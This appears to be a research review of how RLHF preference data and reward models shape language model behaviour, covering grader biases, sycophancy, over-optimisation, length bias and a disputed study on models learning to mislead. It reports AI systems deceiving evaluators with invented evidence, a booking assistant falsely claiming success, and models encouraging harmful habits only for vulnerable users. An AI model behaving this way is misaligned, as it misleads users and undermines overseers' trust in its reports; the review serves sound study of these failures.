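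*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that graders share some mistakes because sustained stress changes what they reward, and graders working under the same conditions shift in the same direction. Suppose that rested graders choose a soothing reply over a plain one 50% of the time and strained graders choose it 60% of the time. If half the labels come from strained graders, the overall rate will be 55% however many labels the developer collects.

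The paper contains definitions, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot audit, but no data from graders. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who rank chatbot answers.

### Confident answers hide errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether overall ratings reflect particular kinds of error. One group of crowd workers marked 900 texts for ten error types, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it too, but much less.

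When the researchers slipped in a reply to a different request, workers rated it below the reply it was paired with more than 97% of the time, which shows they were paying attention. But they also marked these replies as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though pairing a reply with the wrong request doesn't change whether it is factual or consistent. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge each error.

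In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or with authority. New groups of workers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked 300 of them as the experts. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
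| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Experts found the most errors in the assertive answers, where crowd workers found the fewest. As a rough comparison, workers reported errors more than half as often as experts did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as often in assertive ones. More assertive answers also got higher overall quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68.

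The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent about three minutes on each pair. That is little time to check two texts for several kinds of error, so the gap may reflect time as much as expertise. The experts had also designed the study, and the researchers say the expert labels aren't strictly unbiased.

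This problem was hard to detect from how often workers agreed. In the first experiment, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a level that Hosking and colleagues call good. When most people mark most answers as correct, they can agree and still miss the same errors.

The study also suggests that RLHF may make a model more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Cohere had also trained its model on preference scores, but without the reinforcement learning loop. The models differ in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary.

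### Convincing agreement with a false belief

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested whether people can resist a well-written falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One reply corrected the user and explained the error. Another agreed with the user. To make this second reply as persuasive as they could, the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

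Five crowd workers judged each pair without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, was worse at identifying as false. None of these workers had stated the false belief, so pride doesn't explain their mistakes. They made them because they couldn't tell which argument was sound, and more labels from the same kind of worker would not fix that.

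Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained on a mix of human and AI judgements, had the same weakness. It usually gave the explained correction a higher score than the flattering falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the falsehood higher for 95% of all misconceptions.

The researchers then used this reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. For about three quarters of the hardest misconceptions, at least one of those answers was truthful, but the reward model chose a truthful one for only about a quarter.

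### Paid graders and users

In most preference datasets, paid graders with written instructions judge the answers. User feedback comes from people who judge replies to their own questions, usually without instructions. Users know what they wanted, but Shapira and colleagues conjecture that they may also be more biased than graders towards answers that agree with them.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of judge, using data from three sources. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. HH-RLHF has paid workers who judge as if the request were their own. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and aims to capture diverse values. An AI grader rated how far each reply validated the user's claim and judged whether the claim was sound. Its verdict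 on whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority of human labels in 92% of test cases.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the winning reply was more validating than the losing one, minus the percentage in which it was less validating.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF (paid) | Chatbot Arena (users) | Community Alignment (paid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
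| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two replies were equally validating. When they differed, the more validating one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Overall, Arena's users were no keener on validation than HH-RLHF's paid workers. But when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Arena's users strongly favoured the validating reply, while the paid workers showed little preference or leaned slightly the other way. The gap in favour of validating replies also rose in Arena from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

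This fits the conjecture but isn't a clean test of it, because the three datasets have different questions, models and instructions, and the two paid groups differ from each other as much as from the users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who judges, what they see and what they are asked to do.

### Advice about people's own conflicts

The most detailed study of how people respond to validation is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The study first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and seven open models.

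On 3,027 general requests for advice, the human endorsement rate was 39%, and the models' rate was on average 48% higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, even though the community had decided in every case that the poster had. Given 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

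The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be the average of these three results, in percentage points. The researchers selected Reddit posts for which the human rate was zero. For the advice requests and the harmful statements, the rates count only replies that clearly took a side, which were fewer than a third of a typical model's replies.

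Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. In half the conditions the chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and in the other half it did not.

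| Effect of a validating reply (points on a 7-point scale) | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

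Participants also trusted the validating chatbot's competence and integrity more, by 6 to 9%. Many described it as objective or fair. In an exploratory analysis of messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received validation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. This is a problem for any method that relies on people's ratings to detect bad advice, because people can still be swayed by a source they distrust.

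These ratings differ from the comparisons used in training. Each participant saw one kind of reply and the researchers compared group averages, so nobody chose between a validating answer and a critical one. The researchers also left out neutral replies because people tended to read them as approval, so the experiments can't separate a liking for validation from a dislike of being told off. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, but they did not train a model to test this. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after complaints about flattery, bears more directly on that question.

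### Whether length and warmth are flaws

A preference for long, warm or agreeable answers is a bias only if those traits don't make answers better. A longer answer may explain more, and an upset user may need kindness. Distinguishing bias from sound judgment requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same graders.

Hosking and colleagues compared crowd workers' ratings with experts' error checks for two traits, complex language and assertiveness. The workers gave somewhat higher ratings to answers in complex language, and experts found factual errors in 18.6% of those, against 25.0% of answers in simple language. The workers also preferred assertive answers, but these were less accurate than cautious ones. Part of that difference arose because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

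Ratings also rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves, roughly as one would expect if people wanted information rather than length itself. Rewarding explanation is sensible because an explained correction is more useful than a bare one, but it can also cause harm. When the reward model scored responses to false beliefs, this reward for explanation put a well-explained falsehood above a bare truth 95% of the time. Training a model on length alone can show how much of the usual gain comes from length.

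Cheng and colleagues varied the style of a reply separately from whether it endorsed the user. Endorsement raised both rated quality and willingness to ask again, while a friendly, human-sounding tone had no significant effect on either. A preference for warmth therefore doesn't explain why people rated endorsing replies higher.

This objection is stronger against the finding that graders favour agreement. Users are often right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found clear preferences for validation when the claim was valid, so an audit that counts all agreement as sycophancy overstates the problem. But a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims.

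### From graders' choices to a trained model

An audit estimates which traits win comparisons, but not how training changes those traits. A weak preference can have a large effect. If the reward model learns the 56 to 44 advantage of a typical strong trait, the ideal optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 11. A preference in the data can also fail to show up, because amplification depends on how the trait correlates with reward among the starting model's own answers. When Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model, the chosen answers gave in to users' stated beliefs less often as N grew, even though the human data favoured matching the user. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, some forms of sycophancy increased, such as praising an argument because the user liked it.

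An assistant's sycophancy may not come from its graders. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. It raised OLMo 3's score on every benchmark, but it reduced how often SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, by more than 5 points in each case.

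That is good evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about human graders. Open models lack fully documented human preference data, so the comparisons used to train these three families may have come largely from AI graders, and the audits of crowd workers and users don't cover AI graders' preferences.

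## Training experiments in which the right answer is known

To find out what a model learns from imperfect judgements, researchers train it on one reward and then score its answers with another measure that they trust more. If both scores rise, the answers have improved, but if only the training reward rises, the model has just learned to score well on that reward. The trusted measure may be a large reward model, a panel of AI judges, an answer key or a set of unit tests, and these vary in reliability.

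### The true score rises and then falls

Human judgements cost too much for researchers to measure true quality at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

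The small reward model's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting model. Two formulas fit the average gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

R is the gain over the starting model. The constant a sets how fast the true score improves at first, b sets how fast the improvement wears off, and each method has its own values of both. The gain peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the peak is a gain of a²/4b at d = a/2b, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain doesn't fall to zero until about 2.7 times that distance.

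Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from runs with N up to 1,000, and it then fit a run with N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

A larger reward model lowers b, so the gain peaks at a larger N and reaches a higher value. As an invented example, suppose a is 1. If b is 0.25, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.0, when N is about 150. If b is 0.2, it peaks at 1.25, when N is about 1,400.

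More comparisons also help, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times made no difference. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

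The KL penalty made a run settle closer to the starting model, but at any given distance from that model, the gold score was no higher than in a run without the penalty. In this set-up the penalty worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

Random error alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the small reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting high-scoring answers then partly selects for positive noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true score still rises. For the true score to fall, the reward model must make systematic errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving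 longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers should reduce this problem. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

The gold score also comes from a reward model, so it can be wrong. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 draws, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, its top answer described a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. The experiment therefore measures how far a small reward model drifts from a large one. The researchers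 acknowledge that it leaves out the errors graders themselves make.

### How far more comparisons go

Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the trusted measure. That formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula. The evidence that win rate rises and then falls is therefore stronger than that for either exact curve. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

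Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one with newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each reward model, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts.

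The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 brings half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. The pattern was similar but looser when the researchers added enough noise to flip about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, the logarithm itself fitted about as well as its square root.

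They also prove an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term in the brackets sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons gains nothing by moving the policy far from the starting model, and risks over-optimisation.

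The proof assumes that each answer's quality is unrelated to every other's, so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. Real reward models generalise to new answers. The experiments used only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, without policy training or human preferences. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score. A developer who relies on human graders would have to pay to estimate that score.

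### What a reward for length alone achieves

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the usual improvement comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped answers by length in 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

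They then replaced the reward model with a formula that gives the highest reward to answers of a chosen length, and kept the KL penalty. In a simpler comparison without reinforcement learning, they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after ordinary PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
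| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the starting model, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward matched the learned one on all three datasets. This reflects badly on these reward models, but it doesn't mean the judges simply preferred longer text. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48%. Without the KL penalty, the length reward produced even longer answers on two of the datasets and did worse there. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents padding and repetition, so the model has to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length.

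The trusted measure is weak here because the win rates come from a panel of AI judges run on OpenAI's models, which may themselves favor longer answers, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The experiment is better evidence about the reward models than about the quality of the answers.

The reward models' preference for length was much stronger than the preference in their training data. In WebGPT, the longer answer won 56% of the comparisons, but the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model predicted only 53% of choices correctly, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On Stack, a reward model trained on balanced data still predicted 62% of choices. PPO with that model produced shorter answers than the starting model did, and these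 answers beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Removing the advantage for length improved the result when the comparisons contained enough information about other qualities.

### Approval without correctness

In those experiments a model exploited a reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same training also makes people worse at spotting errors, using human evaluators and tasks that have an answer key.

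The reading comprehension experiment used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. The programming experiment used APPS, in which a program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's unit tests, which average 34 per problem.

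The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models with PPO, using three rewards. For the questions, they used a task-specific reward model trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Too few human evaluations existed for programming, so the reward there was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers based this rule on a pilot study in which evaluators mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests. The rule agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

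The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, hired through a freelancing site, and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO. Each comparison covered 250 questions.

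| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Depending on the setting, 71 to 90% of evaluators made more errors.

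The evaluators' written reasons suggest how this happened. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after PPO, but after PPO the evidence was more relevant and each argument kept to one answer. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

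As a control, the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. PPO could therefore improve these models when the reward was right, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the misleading answers.

Wen and colleagues concluded that standard RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. That conclusion depends on whether the training they used was standard.

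### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the code from this work, which they had planned to build on. In the question-answering setting with the general reward, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But each of their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

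The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length, to save memory. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and classified 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. During PPO, the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story.

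A model in this position can hardly learn to be right, because it usually can't identify the correct answer and neither can the reward model. Two equally polished arguments get the same score even if only one fits the story, and a more plausible argument gets a higher score. In the original general-reward setting, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, where guessing would give 50%.

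Chandna and colleagues then corrected that setup by giving the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, switching to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

Part of this large improvement may come from the repaired model learning the format and recovering a reading ability that Llama 3.1 already had. The model started at chance level even though it had the whole story, which Chandna and colleagues attribute mostly to limited fine-tuning. Early in training, some of its responses also ran out of space before giving an answer. Their separate training curves show a rise from 36% to 70%.

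They also put the faults back while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the model learned so little. In the original, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it did not. The faults alone don't account for that decline, so the change of model or prompting must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that the two faults were entirely responsible, which goes further than this test supports.

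The original team defended both choices as realistic. They pointed out that common training software shortens long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The argument about time is partly convincing, because most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens and the evaluators had three minutes. It applies less well to the task-specific reward model, because the people whose judgements trained that model had no time limit. The defence of shortened inputs is weaker still, because a developer who noticed that a model was missing the text it was answering questions about would fix the problem, though some developers may well make this mistake.

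The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues redid the training in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They retrained in only one setting partly because each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days. They found milder issues in the programming setting, where about a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit and the cap on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They did not test how much either issue contributed.

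The human measurements are still valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. People with access to the passage accepted wrong answers far more often after PPO than before, and more persuasive errors are a plausible result whenever a reward can't detect errors. The programming result also keeps much of its value as evidence, since most of the problems were complete and a reward based on two easy tests is a reasonable approximation of a hurried reviewer. But the question-answering experiments no longer support the claim that ordinary, competently run RLHF has this effect, or that the effect would be anywhere near 24 points.

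### Training on users' approval

A user may lack crucial information even when the training code works perfectly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. (Carroll also advised on the critique of Wen and colleagues, and Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.)

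The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small assistant with safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained it on those ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single ratings instead of pairs.

In the clearest case, an assistant booked tickets with a tool that the experimenters controlled, so they knew whether a booking had succeeded. The tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the user tended to give a thumbs down if the assistant admitted the failure. Over training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.

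In three other settings, users asked for support with a harmful habit, for advice about trying something harmful, or for views on politics. The assistant learned to encourage users who wanted encouragement, to leave out risks and to agree with extreme opinions. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model almost never showed them except in some of the advice cases, and training could only reinforce answers that the model happened to produce.

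Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise those users and encouraged only them. It behaved normally with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to find with standard tests. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harm only a little but improved scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that an AI judge flagged worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

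These results show what KTO does with such feedback, but give little evidence of how often real users provide it. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful answers. They also wrote background text, which the assistant could read, describing the vulnerable 2% as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Most real users provide weaker cues than this, and Williams and colleagues call the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. The booking result requires only that users dislike bad news and can't see whether the booking went through when they rate a reply, and both are likely to be true of real customers.

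### When a higher reward means a more correct answer

Training improved correctness in these experiments when the reward could detect errors and the model could avoid them. The repaired reading task met both conditions, and so did the control experiments in which Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness. If those controls used the same shortened stories, the model must have learned from the text that remained or from clues in the questions. In the original reading task, the policy and the reward model lacked most or all of the text.

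Giving information only to the model does not ensure an honest or correct answer if the reward does not favour one. The booking assistant had received the error message and learned to hide it. The programming model usually had the full problem, but rewarding it for passing two easy tests taught it to pass easy tests.

Even graders who have access to the facts don't always use them. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had the passage on their screens but only three minutes to check it. They missed many errors in convincing answers, as did the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study.

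The gold-model experiments show that even a reward that detects most errors improves answers only up to a point. A developer can't tell from the training reward when that point has passed, but can look for it by having experts thoroughly check a random sample of answers at intervals during training. The sample can be small compared with the training data because it is used only to check whether correctness is still rising.

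## Blind comparisons and leaderboards

Thorough expert checks are slow, so developers more often show people two models' answers to the same prompt, hide which model wrote which, and ask which answer is better. Much of the best-known evidence for preference training comes from such comparisons.

### What a win rate measures

A win rate depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judges, so it means little without them. It also measures how often judges prefer one model's answers, but not by how much. Suppose models A and B give the same answers except on a fifth of the prompts, where A is right and B is wrong. If judges notice every error and split evenly on identical answers, A wins 60% of comparisons. Model C repeats all of B's answers, errors included, but lays them out more neatly. If judges pick the neater answer nine times in ten, C wins 90% of comparisons with B.

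Preference training optimizes almost the same thing that blind comparisons measure, because it rewards the model for answers that the reward model expects graders to choose. If similar graders then prefer the trained model on similar prompts, the training has met its objective, but the graders may share errors of judgment that the comparison can't reveal. Blind comparisons are still useful for comparing the gain from preference training with the gain from a larger model, and for checking whether judges who had no part in the training also prefer the trained model.

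### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Many Reddit users add a short summary to their own posts. The researchers used these summaries for supervised fine-tuning and as the baseline in the evaluation. They kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the influence of length.

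In Ziegler and colleagues' earlier project, graders had rewarded copying that the researchers did not want. This team hired graders through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and supervised them more closely, with detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. The graders agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

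Graders preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter preference-trained model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The larger preference-trained model did better still, and graders preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time even after a correction for length. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

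Graders also scored the summaries separately for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the post's main points. The preference-trained models did better on all three, especially coverage. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for advice about his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. The supervised model's summary mentioned the date and the beach. The preference-trained model's summary also said that it was his first date, that it was the next day and that they were cycling.

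Graders gave a perfect overall score to only 23% of the posters' summaries. The supervised model, which had learned by imitating summaries of this quality, earned a perfect score 20% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences earned one 45% of the time. Preference training let a model write better summaries than the people it had first imitated. But the researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written examples, so the experiment doesn't show that comparing summaries is a better use of graders' time than writing them.

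The models' skill at summarising extended beyond the one website they had trained on. Without any training on news, the 6.7-billion-parameter model summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effects of excessive optimisation, using human judges rather than the gold model that Gao and colleagues later used. They trained several policies against an early reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had graders compare the results with the posters' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. When the policies were optimised for ROUGE, a formula that counts overlapping phrases, the win rate peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

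### InstructGPT against larger models

Ouyang and colleagues went beyond a single task and used prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into its Playground, a web page for trying the company's models. About 57% of these prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, such as a story about a bear at the beach, while only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. For the evaluation, they used prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

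Graders preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. At 175 billion parameters each, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples of the desired behaviour. Both figures include the effect of supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning, which comes closest to isolating the effect of preference training. Preference training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

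The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar. New graders who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the first 40 or so graders. However, the new graders came from the same hiring companies, so they may well have shared the first group's blind spots.

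The researchers also trained one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. InstructGPT won 78% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 79% with the T0 model. These results reflect the choice of prompts more than preference training, since the supervised model, trained on only about 13,000 prompts, also beat both. Public collections mostly contain tasks that a program can score, but customers mostly wanted help with other kinds of tasks.

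Some of the improvement was in accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Graders could check these answers against the text, which makes these figures more reliable than their judgments on general knowledge.

Graders' instructions also appear to have affected the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that it learned to hedge because they had told graders to reward humility. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions more readily. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more toxic text when told to be biased and offensive.

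### The alignment tax and its repair

Preference training made the model worse on several public tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models. For every test except TruthfulQA, the prompts included solved examples from the same test.

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO | PPO with pretraining text mixed in |
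|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25 | 27 | 75 | 69 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 70 | 66 | 52 | 70 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35 | 36 | 28 | 33 |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 79 | 74 | 76 | 82 |
| French to English translation | 40 | 35 | 27 | 37 |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Almost all of the gain on this test came from preference training. Supervised fine-tuning had made the model's answers true more often, but mainly when they gave little information. These results come from AI graders trained for the test. The researchers call the improvement in people's ratings small but significant.

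The prompt also mattered a great deal. With instructions to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the PPO model gave answers that were true 88% of the time, but both true and informative only 38% of the time.

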